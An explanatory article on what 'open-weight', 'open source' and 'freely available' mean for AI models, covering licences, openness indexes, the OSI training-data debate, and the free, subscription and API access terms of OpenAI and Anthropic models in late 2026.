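# Open-weight and closed AI models: what counts as freely available, and why access terms matter for tracking capabilities

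## What "freely available" can mean

Companies allow different levels of access to their AI models. A company may publish the model itself as files that anyone can download, or keep the files and let people use the model over the internet, free or for a fee. Some companies admit only approved users, and some keep a model for their own staff. People call several of these arrangements "open" or "freely available", so it is hard to tell from those terms alone what the public could do with AI at a given date.

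The main distinction is access to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The public can download the weights of an open-weight model, whatever conditions the licence sets on their use. A closed model's weights are not public, even if millions of people use the model through a website.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked publicly available models on December 3, 2026, using an index that combines many tests. Claude Fable 5.2, a closed model from the American company Anthropic, came first with 368 points. The strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, which a closed model had reached about three months earlier. Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on December 1, led the American open-weight models with 323.

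### Weights, apps, APIs and downloads

A language model is a very large calculation that takes in text and produces text. Software splits the user's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns them into numbers. It combines those numbers with the model's weights, mostly by multiplying and adding, to get a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The weights are set during training and don't change in ordinary use, so anyone who has them, along with suitable hardware and software, can run the model.

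Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters (the weights and some related numbers) and uses 104 billion of them at a time. These figures come from *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a comparison of open-weight models by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI systems. For closed models, developers may keep even the size secret. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture and training data of Claude Fable 5, a predecessor of Fable 5.2, as undisclosed.

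Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3.1 Pro in three ways, which illustrate different kinds of access. On October 23, 2026, the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced that people could use the model through its app and its API, and promised the weights by November 4. In the app, a person types a request, Moonshot's computers run the model, and the answer appears on the screen. An API, or programming interface, lets a customer's own software send requests to the hosted model, usually for a fee based on the amount of text processed. The weights became available for download on November 4, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that they were on Hugging Face, a website where developers post models, for anyone to run independently.

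Running a downloaded model takes more work than opening an app, because the user has to copy the files to their own or rented machines and run them with serving software. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), quoting the news site TechCrunch, names SGLang and vLLM as the most popular programs for this. In return, the user gains control over the model. Amazon (2026) said it published Ergo's weights for customers who want to run a model on their own hardware or customise it with their own data.

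With hosted access, the company that runs the computers keeps control. By default, Anthropic keeps Fable 5.2 users' data for 30 days for safety monitoring, according to its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic also sends many questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models. The same page links to an announcement that the earlier Claude Fable 5 had become unavailable, and to a later one that Anthropic had restored access. Moonshot AI could not interrupt the use of Kimi K3.1 Pro in this way, because other people now have copies.

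People may be able to download a model's weights but not have the means to run it. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes release, which is a developer making some part of a system available, from access, which is people having the practical means to use it. Its simplest example is that serving a model's weights requires computing infrastructure. Most people who use a large open-weight model will therefore do so on someone else's computers, and publishing the weights gives them more providers to choose from. Artificial Analysis counted 19 companies offering Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service.

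The twelve days between the app and the download matter to anyone recording release dates. Moonshot AI described Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model on October 23, when outsiders could use it only through hosted services. Until the weights became available for download on November 4, it was a closed model whose maker had promised to publish them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) has a separate category in its rankings for such cases, "weights promised, not shipped".

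### Open-weight, open-source, free tier and paid

People confuse four labels, two of which describe what a developer has published. "Open-weight" means only that the public can download the model's weights. "Open-source AI" means that the developer has also released the code and information about the training data, under terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share the model. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, maintains a formal definition. The other two labels describe what a user pays for hosted access. A free tier requires no payment but usually has limits, and paid access requires a subscription or a charge per use.

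Because the labels describe different things, several can apply to one model. Kimi K3.1 Pro is open-weight, but most people who use it through an API pay for it. In Artificial Analysis' November 2026 comparison of twelve open-weight models, eleven had a price for hosted use. A closed model can have a free tier, but its users still have no access to the weights.

The term "open source" causes the most confusion, because many people use it for any model they can download. Artificial Analysis notes this usage in its definition of open-weight. Mozilla's report has "open source" in its title but uses "open" to mean downloadable weights unless it states otherwise. None of the sixteen notable open releases Mozilla examined in August 2026 came with the description of training data that the formal definition of open source requires. Some developers release more. Mozilla mentions a Swiss public consortium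 that published the weights, data and training code for its national model.

The confusion is not new. Brammer's *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (2023) pointed out that Meta had branded Llama 2 as open source while setting special terms for the largest developers and forbidding its use to train other models.

### Three meanings of "free"

"Free" can mean that a model costs nothing to use. K2 Horizon 375B, from the Institute of Foundation Models, was the only model in Artificial Analysis' comparison with a hosted price of $0.00. That price may not last, since whoever runs the service can start charging.

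"Freely available" can also mean that use is unrestricted. One example is LLaDA2.2-mini, a small model that the developer Inclusion AI released in September 2026. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open-weight models, lists its licence as Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that allows any use, including commercial use, on light conditions such as keeping the copyright notices. The user still has to pay for the computing.

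Finally, it can mean that nobody has to approve the user. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, is free in this sense. The newsletter Interconnected reported when the weights came out that anyone with enough computing power could download the 1.56-terabyte package and run the model without dealing with its maker. However, Moonshot AI's licence requires companies that sell access to hosted models to sign a separate agreement before any commercial use if they and their affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months.

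A model can be free in all three senses at once. K2 Horizon's weights are public under Apache 2.0, so the model is free of charge on a hosted service, free of restrictions on use and free of a gatekeeper. It is also much weaker than the leading models. It scored 18 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. Anyone claiming that "the best AI is free" would need to specify which sense of "free" and which model they mean.

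### A ladder of access

A fixed set of categories is more useful than the word "open" for records that cover many models. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, maintains one of the main public collections of such records, documented in *Data on AI Models* (2025). Epoch AI sorts models by how the public can access them, and three of its six labels cover open weights. (The definitions are in the documentation's row for training code, although they describe access to the model.) The examples below come from data that Epoch AI published with a May 2026 analysis.

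| Epoch AI's label | What the public can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased | Nothing; there is no public access | AI Co-Mathematician (Google DeepMind, May 2026) |
| Hosted access (no API) | Use the model only through a hosted service, such as an app | Inflection-1 (Inflection AI, June 2023) |
| API access | Send requests from software, and possibly use an app as well | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI, April 2026) |
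| Open weights (non-commercial) | Download and run the model, but not for business | Baichuan1-7B (Baichuan, June 2023) |
| Open weights (restricted use) | Download and run the model within other limits in the licence | Gemma 4 31B (Google DeepMind, April 2026) |
| Open weights (unrestricted) | Download and run the model without such limits | Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI, April 2026) |

Irene Solaiman and Brammer published precursors to this ladder in 2023. Solaiman described a gradient of release methods for generative AI. Brammer's seven levels, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, separated downloads that need the developer's approval from those that do not.

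Each model and version needs its own access label, because a company's reputation is a poor guide to how it releases a particular model. Alibaba has released many open-weight models in its Qwen series, but Epoch AI lists Qwen 3.6 Plus under API access. OpenAI, known for closed models, published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 with unrestricted weights. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking is labeled as restricted use, while its later Kimi K2.6 is labeled as unrestricted.

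The ladder also leaves out price, so a free tier and an expensive subscription can end up under the same label. And it has no clear place for restricted access, where the developer or a government approves each user. For example, security teams have to apply for the advanced cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. Calling this "unreleased" would hide that some outsiders use the model, and calling it "API access" would suggest that any customer can. It seems safer to record restricted access separately.

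Epoch AI's documentation gives an access label for 2,881 of 3,731 models, or 77%. A missing label is a gap in the data and does not mean that a model is unreleased. In the data for the May analysis, for instance, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash has a release date of May 19, 2026 but no access label.

### From a capability to a public capability

Capability tracking means recording what AI systems can do, when, and for whom. News reports usually cover what the systems can do and often when, but a claim like "AI can now do X" tends to omit who can use them, which depends on access.

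The claim that AI can now answer almost three-quarters of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level reasoning across many disciplines, is based on the 74.2% that Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5.2. The exact model matters because the previous version, Fable 5.1, scored 65.6%, and someone with access to "Claude" may have either version or a smaller model. Fable 5.2 is named claude-fable-5-2 in the API.

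The model is hosted, and access is paid. Individuals need a subscription, and developers can use the API or one of several cloud companies. API customers pay $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output. At the output rate, 50,000 tokens written for one hard question would cost $2. The capability became publicly available on November 9, 2026, when Anthropic released the model, though Anthropic may well have had it earlier.

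The test settings are the part people most often leave out. Anthropic's score is for the model with tools, at its highest available effort level and with safeguards on. Effort controls how much the model reasons before answering, and customers who choose a lower level may get worse results. The safeguards make it less clear which model the score describes, because in most of Anthropic's own applications, questions that trip the biology safeguards go to Claude Opus 5 and those that trip the cybersecurity safeguards go to Claude Opus 4.8. Mozilla notes that an independent ranking scored the earlier Fable 5 in the same way, as a deployed system with fallbacks. The deployed system is the right thing to measure for a claim about public access, because it is what customers get, but its score may understate what the underlying model can do.

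A careful version of the claim would be longer, but another person could check every part of it: since November 9, 2026, paying users have had access to Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, maximum effort and safeguards on, in results that Anthropic published.

The same table lists a score of 89.6% in the Fable 5.2 column for a test of rediscovering known software vulnerabilities. A small note attributes that score to Mythos 5.2, so anyone who copies the number without the note would credit it to the wrong model. The claim "AI can now rediscover nine in ten of these vulnerabilities" would describe a capability that approved security teams can apply for. An ordinary subscriber to Fable 5.2 should expect safeguards to block or limit such work.

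Authoritative sources also publish claims without these facts. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists among its key developments that AI agents can now "reliably complete" some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. The sentence does not specify the model, access route or price. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the same month as the report, and Mozilla, using data from the evaluation organisation METR, gives that model a figure of about 12 hours. Much of the difference probably comes from the standard of success, since Mozilla's figure is for tasks that the model completes only half the time. Without the model and the test settings, a reader could easily mistake the difference for a twenty-four-fold improvement.

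## Checking a downloadable model's licence, data and code

An outsider can usually find out from the developer's pages whether a model is only open-weight or also open source. The four steps are to find the official weights and confirm that they download, read the licence, look for the training code, and look for the training data or a description of it. A model needs to pass only the first step to be open-weight, but must pass all four to be open source.

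The usual standard is the Open Source AI Definition, which the Open Source Initiative (OSI) approved in October 2024. It requires that anyone be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission. Developers must also provide the system's parameters, its code and information about its training data, which an engineer would want in order to change the system. The same requirements apply to "open source weights", so weights published alone do not qualify.

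The Open Source Initiative (OSI) does not certify models. It says in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* that it will review legal documents but not individual AI systems. Open Future supported OSI's definition in *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness*, but argued that somebody would have to check the systems as well as the licences. For now, whoever wants to use the "open source AI" label has to do that checking.

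### Finding the official weights

The best place to start is the developer's own repository, because copies elsewhere can have different terms and dates. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 under what it calls a Modified MIT License. NVIDIA also hosts the model, but its page, *Kimi-K2.6* (2026), puts use under the NVIDIA Open Model Agreement and lists Moonshot AI's licence as additional information. The page also dates the Hugging Face release to April 29, while Epoch AI gives April 20. Someone who relied on NVIDIA's page could record the wrong licence and a date nine days late.

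The next step is to check that the files are there and that their size is plausible. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, so its 1.56-terabyte download holds about 4.5 bits per parameter. That is plausible because Moonshot AI stored most of an earlier model's weights as 4-bit numbers. A repository with only a description and a few megabytes of files is probably a placeholder for weights the developer has promised but not yet published.

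Some developers require users to sign an agreement or request access before they can get a model's files. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *Llama 3.3*, users must sign Meta's licence agreement before they can inspect that model's weights. The model is still publicly downloadable if Meta accepts everyone who signs, but access is closer to restricted when a developer reviews requests and rejects some. The same entry reports finding no Hugging Face page for the base model, the version before Meta trained it to follow instructions, so a record should specify which version the public can get.

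### Reading the licence

The best evidence of a model's licence is a licence file in the official repository. A tag on the web page is weaker evidence because it can disagree with the files. Hugging Face user namton1727 pointed out in *Missing Apache 2.0 LICENSE File* that the page for one of Google's Gemma 4 models had an Apache 2.0 tag but no licence file. Google's release announcement, *Gemma 4* (2026), confirms the licence.

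The definition requires "OSI-approved terms" for parameters. OSI avoided the word "licence" because it is unclear whether copyright covers model weights. Developers mostly either use MIT or Apache 2.0, two short software licences that OSI approved long ago, or write their own. These licences differ mainly in who needs permission, what credit the user owes and which uses the developer forbids.

| Licence | Who must ask permission | Notices and credit | Limits on use |
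|---|---|---|---|
| MIT or Apache 2.0 (including Gemma 4) | Nobody | Keep the copyright and licence notices | None |
| Modified MIT (Kimi K2) | Nobody | As MIT, and very large products must display "Kimi K2" | None |
| Kimi K3 License | Model-hosting businesses above a revenue threshold | As MIT, and very large products must display "Kimi K3" | Must comply with the law |
| Llama 4 Community License | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users | Include a set notice with every copy | Meta's use policy, which also excludes some users in the EU |
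| Gemma Terms of Use (before Gemma 4) | Nobody | Include a notice and the terms, and mark changed files | Google's prohibited-use policy |

Under Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, a company must request a licence from Meta, which Meta may or may not grant, if the company and its affiliates had more than 700 million users in the calendar month before the Llama 4 release date. A start-up that passed 700 million users a year after the release would not fall under this clause. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* has the same test, based on the Llama 3.2 release date.

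Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which is part of the licence, withholds the rights to any multimodal Llama 4 model (one that handles images as well as text, for example) from people domiciled in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there. They may still use a product that someone else has built with such a model. A German firm could download the files but would have no licence to build on them.

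Moonshot AI's terms have become stricter. Moonshot AI (2025) released Kimi K2 under the MIT licence with one added sentence, which requires any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to prominently display "Kimi K2". Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* repeats that rule with the new name and also requires larger model-hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement. The display rule's $20 million threshold applies to a product's monthly revenue, while the hosting rule's $20 million threshold applies to the whole corporate group's revenue over twelve months.

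The hosting rule therefore depends on the company's type of business as well as its size. A group with $500 million in annual revenue, including $1 million from renting out access to models, needs an agreement before it uses Kimi K3 commercially, but a hosting start-up with $19 million does not. Nor does a large accounting-software company that builds the model into one feature of its product, as long as no affiliate runs a hosting business. Purely internal use is exempt, as is use through Moonshot AI or its certified partners. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* called the threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. The threshold has not kept other hosts away. Willison found seven providers offering Kimi K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day the weights came out.

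Google has moved the other way, releasing Gemma 4 under the Apache 2.0 licence. The *Gemma Terms of Use*, which still apply to earlier Gemma models, forbid a list of uses and require anyone who passes the model on to hold the next user to the same list. They also cover other models trained on Gemma's output to imitate it. Google reserves the right to restrict, "remotely or otherwise", any use that it reasonably believes breaks the terms. If a user breaks them, Google can end the agreement, and the user must then delete every copy. Google would probably struggle to enforce this against a copy on a private machine, but a company with lawyers would take it seriously. Apache 2.0 has none of these restrictions on use.

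MIT and Apache 2.0 meet OSI's standard. The Llama 4 and Kimi K3 licences fail because some users have to ask permission, and the old Gemma terms fail because they forbid some purposes. Kimi K2's licence is harder to judge because its extra sentence only requires the largest users to give credit. Stefano Maffulli, then OSI's executive director, brought the licence up on OSI's licence discussion list when the model came out, in *A new kind of badgeware license?* (Maffulli, 2025). "Badgeware" is software whose licence makes users display the maker's name.

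#### Comparing a database's label with the licence

Epoch AI's access labels depend partly on licences, and a few look wrong. Epoch labels Kimi K2 Thinking as restricted use and Kimi K2.6 as unrestricted, yet the official model cards, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking* and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*, both give the licence as "Modified MIT License". A weaker source, systems-analysis.ru's *Kimi (Moonshot AI)*, reports that the main K2 models all have the name-display requirement. If so, the two models should have the same label. The right label depends on whether that requirement counts as a restriction on use, and anyone who keeps such records should decide that once and apply the decision to every model.

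The restricted-use label for Gemma 4 31B is a clearer mistake, since Google released that model under Apache 2.0. The label may be left over from earlier Gemma models, for which it was correct. The labels don't affect whether the public can download the models, but they would affect a count of models that businesses can use without conditions. For such a count, recording the licence's name and the date of the check is safer than copying a label.

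### Looking for the training code

A permissive licence may cover only part of a model. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under Apache 2.0. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed the licence as "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old". The title of Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) calls the model open source. Saini (2026), in *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, reported that Amanda Brock, the head of the industry body OpenUK, disagreed. Brock said that the licence was a true open-source licence but that the model was not fully open source, because Meta had released only the weights and not the training data, code and other components.

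The definition requires the complete source code used to train and run the system, under OSI-approved licences. This includes the code for processing and filtering the data, the training code with its settings, the testing code, and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model processes. OSI's definition of open-source software doesn't similarly require the code for compilers, the programs that turn source code into something a computer can run. OSI's reason is that compilers are standardised but training code is not, so an engineer needs the original training code to repeat or change the training.

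Most of the code that developers publish with a model is for inference, which means running the finished model. The European Open Source AI Index found only inference code in Meta's repository for Llama 3.3. The Kimi K3 licence defines the software it covers as including "inference and training code", but a licence can cover material that the developer never uploaded. To confirm that training code is available, the person checking has to open the repository and look for scripts that prepare the data and run the training, along with the settings used.

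### Looking for the training data

OSI requires developers to provide "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but it does not require them to publish all their training data. The developer has to describe all the data, including any that it cannot share, and explain where the data came from and how it selected, labelled and filtered them. It also has to list all data that are publicly available or that others can obtain from third parties, even for a fee, and say where to get them.

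OSI's answers to common questions divide training data into four classes. Developers must share data that anyone may copy and pass on. They must give full details of where to find both data that people can inspect online and data that people can obtain or buy. They must describe data they cannot share, such as patient records, in enough detail that a hospital, for example, could build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. The first rule is stricter than the definition itself, which requires only a list of publicly available data and where to obtain it. A developer who links to a public dataset on someone else's site seems to meet the definition, but perhaps not OSI's explanation of it.

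Many descriptions fall far short of either version. Meta's model card for Llama 3.3 describes the data as "a new mix of publicly available online data". Nobody could rebuild a similar system from that description, because it names no datasets and gives no amounts or filtering rules.

### The dispute over training data

Some critics think OSI asks for too little. The European Open Source AI Index, a project that rates models by openness, argues that open-source generative AI must include full access to the sources of its training data. According to OSI's summary, critics worry that anything less would weaken reproducibility, transparency and security.

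The Open Source Initiative (OSI) replies that developers often cannot lawfully share data they may lawfully use. Its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) gives the example of patients who agree to let researchers train a medical AI on their records but not to publish the records. EU copyright law allows some training on copyrighted works without allowing the developer to redistribute them. Copyright also varies by country, so a dataset that is legal to share in one place may be illegal in another. OSI predicts that if it required developers to share all their training data, open-source AI would shrink to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data.

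It also argues that training data are not the equivalent of source code. A programmer changes a program by editing its source code, but an engineer can change a trained model by training it further on new data, without seeing the original data. The volunteers who helped draft the definition concluded that the code for training and data processing mattered more for modifying a system than the data did.

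That argument is convincing for modifying a model but weaker for studying one. A reader might learn from a good description that the developer used a certain web archive and removed duplicates, but not whether the training text included a particular book, the answers to a benchmark, or a document planted to corrupt the model. OSI itself lists copyright clearance and protection against such planted data among the things later developers need to verify. It is also hard to tell whether a description is good enough, because the only full test is to train an equivalent system, which is very expensive for a large model. Anyone who needs to audit the data should therefore check whether the data itself is available, whatever the model's label.

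Others point out that the requirement excludes nearly every leading model. The Decoder reported when the definition came out that many current models, including Llama, did not meet it. It cited Ayah Bdeir, who led AI strategy at Mozilla, as saying that the data requirement went well beyond what most AI companies offered. A strict definition could therefore cover only a few research models while most people keep calling the rest open source. OSI accepts that few models pass. It treats open source as a threshold that a system either meets or doesn't, and objects to companies using the term for open weights alone. The dispute matters partly because the EU's AI Act has exemptions for open-source models.

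Anastasia Stasenko, who runs the AI company Pleias, doubts that the software tradition fits AI at all. Stasenko (2026) writes in *The Commons we have not (yet) created* that open-source software lasted because programmers owned the tools to make it, and because the GPL, a widely used licence, kept free code from becoming proprietary again. "There is no GPL for weights," Stasenko adds. OSI's definition does, however, allow a developer to require others to release modified versions under the same terms, as the GPL does.

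### Mozilla's audit and a fully open model

Mozilla's August 2026 audit is the best recent evidence of how rarely well-known models meet the definition. None of the sixteen releases met the data requirement. However, the accompanying note lists the ten points of OSI's older definition for software, which cover matters such as free redistribution and technology-neutral licences but not training data. The data requirement comes from the 2024 definition, which anyone repeating the audit should use.

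The result also doesn't extend to every open model. For example, the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus is near the top of a European Open Source AI Index list updated in August 2026, just below YuLan-Mini from a Chinese university. When volunteers tested OSI's definition before its release, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. Three others, including BLOOM, would probably have passed with different legal terms. OSI stresses that these results are not certifications.

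Models look much more open when judged by their licences alone. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) reports that five of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have an OSI-approved licence, but cautions that this does not mean they meet the Open Source AI Definition.

OLMo 3, from the research institute Ai2, is an example of a fully open model. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Specification V1.0* gives it top marks for publishing its weights, all its training data, the full technical details, and code that businesses may also use, covering the whole training process.

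### Scoring openness from 0 to 100

Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology* rates models on a scale instead of setting a threshold. The index has six components, each worth 0 to 3 points. Two cover access and licence for the weights, two cover access and licence for the training data, and two cover how much the developer has disclosed about the training method and whether it has released the code. Artificial Analysis scores the data components separately for pre-training, the first and largest stage, and for post-training, which shapes how the model answers, and then averages the two scores. It converts the total, out of 18 points, to a final score out of 100.

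The specification names example models for most scores, so readers can work out totals by hand. The table compares OLMo 3 with DeepSeek V3.2, a typical open-weight model, and with NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B v2, which falls between them.

| Component | DeepSeek V3.2 | Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights: access | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Weights: licence | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Data: access | 0 | 2 | 3 |
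| Data: licence | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Method: disclosure | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Method: code | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Sum (out of 18) | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| Index (out of 100) | 44 | 67 | 89 |

For OLMo 3 the sum is 3 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 16, and 16 ÷ 18 × 100 is about 89. All six of its scores come straight from the specification, but three of DeepSeek V3.2's do not. Its MIT licence earns 3 points under the published rules, and its data licence score is 0 because DeepSeek shared no data. The 0 for code assumes that DeepSeek released neither its training code nor the frameworks it used. If Artificial Analysis gave it one point for openly available frameworks, the total would rise to 9 and the index to 50.

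OLMo 3 loses two points because its data licence requires attribution, which OSI allows. So a model can be open source without scoring 100. No model named in the specification has more than 1 point for its data licence.

The index is useful for comparing how much developers disclose, but the total score can be misleading. A closed model gets 2 points, or 11 on the final scale, if its API shows all of the model's output, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's did. A high score in one area can also hide a serious limit in another. If OLMo 3's licence banned commercial use, the model would still score 72, more than Nemotron Nano 9B v2, which businesses can use. The licence component also misses some important differences. Kimi K2 and Llama 4 both get 1 point, although only Llama 4's licence requires the largest companies to ask for permission. The first component is enough to show whether the public can download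 a model, because only open weights earn 3 points there.

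## Checking who can use a hosted model

When a model's weights are not public, outsiders depend on the hosted access its developer offers. A free tier reaches the most people, followed by subscriptions, APIs and cloud companies that resell the model. Previews reach only users the developer approves, and some models are available only inside the company that made them.

A useful record of hosted access lists the exact model version, the reasoning effort, the usage cap and the available tools. It also includes the countries served, any identity checks, and whether the service can switch the user to a weaker model. Most of this is on the developer's help pages. Companies change those pages often, so the record should also include the date of each page.

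### Free tiers

Free users often get a smaller model than the one in the headlines. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced on October 7 that GPT-6 was coming to ordinary chats in ChatGPT. Subscribers to Plus, the $20 plan, got GPT-6 Sol, while free users and those on the basic Go plan got GPT-6 Luna. Neither is GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the three. Saying that free users now have GPT-6 would be true but misleading, because Luna is probably much weaker than Astra, judging by the API prices in OpenAI's *Flagship models*. At the discounted Flex rates, Astra costs 100 times as much per token as Luna.

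A company's own pages can also disagree. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* lists the free model as GPT-5.6 Luna, from the previous generation. So does another OpenAI help page, although it already mentions GPT-6 Sol. The help pages may be out of date, or OpenAI may have changed the free model again. A dated release note is normally better evidence than an undated FAQ, but here it would be safest to record both names and check the app. The FAQ shows only a relative date, "Updated: 2 days ago", so a saved copy can't be dated unless the person who saved it also noted the day.

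Usage caps on a free tier can depend on the type of task. In *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (August 2026), OpenAI promised free users unlimited text chats and a "Think" button that gives the model more time on hard questions. File uploads, image generation, voice and data analysis still have separate limits. A free user could therefore ask any number of mathematics questions in text, but might reach a limit on questions that require analysing a file.

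Anthropic's free tier does not include the company's strongest public model. Anyone in a supported location can sign up for the free tier with an email address, according to Anthropic's *What is the Pro plan*. But only paying customers can use the Fable models, which include Claude Fable 5.2.

### Subscriptions at $20 a month

ChatGPT Plus and Claude Pro both cost $20 a month in the US, but OpenAI also sells plans called Pro, at $100, $200 and $500 a month. "Available to Pro users" is therefore ambiguous without the company's name.

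Plus subscribers can use GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on November 17, 2026. Digital Matters' *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's pages as of November 19, says they have to select it in Work or Codex, the parts of ChatGPT for longer tasks and programming. The Chat tab kept its existing models at launch. A later version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* says GPT-6.2 is also reaching Chat. A subscriber who checked only the Chat tab on November 19 could have wrongly concluded that the plan excluded the new model.

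The caps are tight for the strongest models. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?* says only that message limits may vary, but its *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex* estimates that a Plus subscriber can send about 5 to 45 messages to GPT-6 Astra in five hours, or 350 to 3,000 to GPT-6 Luna. Sending 100 messages to Astra would therefore take between 3 and 20 of these five-hour windows, with the last message sent between about ten hours and four days after the first, even without the separate weekly limit. These estimates are for GPT-6 Astra, so the limits for GPT-6.2 Astra may differ.

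Anthropic's best public model, Fable 5.2, is available on all paid Claude plans, but Pro subscribers have to buy usage credits on top of their monthly fee to use it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*. Subscribers to the more expensive Max and Ultra plans can spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable models.

A promotion that ended on July 19 let Pro subscribers use Fable 5 without extra charge. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* reported that they would "effectively lose access", because after a one-time $100 credit they would have to pay API prices. At Fable 5.2's API price, ten answers of 50,000 tokens each would cost $20, as much as the subscription. Whether a $20 subscriber "has" Fable 5.2 depends on whether extra charges count, so a record of access should mention them.

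People with a subscription through work may not have the newest model either. GPT-6.2 stays off in ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu workspaces until an owner turns it on. Anthropic leaves Fable 5.2 off for Enterprise customers at first. After seven days it adds the model for staff who already have another Fable model, unless an administrator opts out.

Access to some features depends on the user's location and age. In September 2026 OpenAI launched dots, agents that keep working on a task between conversations. Only adults could use them, and at launch the Pro plans did not include them in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. The claim "ChatGPT can now do this" would therefore have been true at launch for an adult Pro subscriber in Texas but not for one in France.

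### When the service switches models

A hosted service may answer with a different model from the one the user selected. If ChatGPT users reach the limit for Thinking, the setting for harder questions, OpenAI may continue the conversation with another model. OpenAI's *Luna Reserve in Codex and ChatGPT Work* also describes a fallback mode that lets some subscribers continue with the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna after they use up their normal allowance. ChatGPT can also switch models for safety reasons, as Anthropic does when a question to Fable 5.2 triggers its safeguards.

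An upgrade can also change which model a person uses. Digital Matters notes that new chats in ChatGPT Work move to the newer model if the setting is left on "Default". Two people who used the same setting a week apart may therefore have used different models. For a claim about a particular result, the record should name the model that produced the answer if the service shows it, and otherwise note that a switch was possible.

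### APIs and cloud resellers

An API usually gives the clearest record, because the customer's software has to name the model and can set the reasoning effort. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model's ID, `gpt-6-astra`, its maximum input and output lengths, and five effort levels from "low" to "max". The ID contains no date, so it would not reveal a later change to the model. OpenAI's price list has an even vaguer entry, `chat-latest`, whose name suggests that it refers to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses. Anyone recording an API result should note the test date as well as the ID.

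Tools such as web search are separate items in the API. OpenAI charges $10 per 1,000 web searches, plus the cost of the text that the model reads. If a developer reports a score "with tools", an API customer may have to set up and pay for similar tools to get the same performance.

Not every model with a published price is open to every customer. OpenAI's price list includes `gpt-6-cyber`, at $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens, and `gpt-6-rosalind`, a life sciences model. OpenAI labels both "Trusted Access", which means it has to approve the user first.

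Cloud companies that resell a model may use a different name for it, add it on a different date or offer it in fewer regions. The record should include the reseller's model ID, region and date. It should also list the location of the computers separately from the user's location. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra could not run on computers in the United Arab Emirates when it came out, but according to the release notes, this restriction did not depend on where the user was.

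### OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms compared

The table shows what the two companies offered in late 2026. API prices are per million tokens.

| Access | Models | Limits and conditions | Page and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, free | GPT-6 Luna, or GPT-5.6 Luna according to the FAQ | Unlimited text chats, with separate limits on files, images, voice and data analysis | OpenAI's release notes, October 7; OpenAI's FAQ, undated |
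| OpenAI, Plus ($20 a month) | GPT-6 Sol in Chat; GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in Work and Codex, and reaching Chat | Message caps that vary; possible switch to another model | OpenAI's release notes, October 7; OpenAI's model page, undated, after November 17 |
| OpenAI, API | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Astra: $8 input, $40 output; Sol: $2 input, $10 output | OpenAI's price list, undated, after November 17 |
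| Anthropic, free | No Fable models | Sign-up by email in supported locations | Anthropic's Pro page, undated; Anthropic's Fable page, undated, after November 9 |
| Anthropic, Pro ($20 a month) | Fable 5.2 only with usage credits | Five-hour and weekly limits on the plan's included use | The same two pages |
| Anthropic, API | Fable 5.2 | $8 input, $40 output | Fable 5.2 product page, undated, after November 9 |

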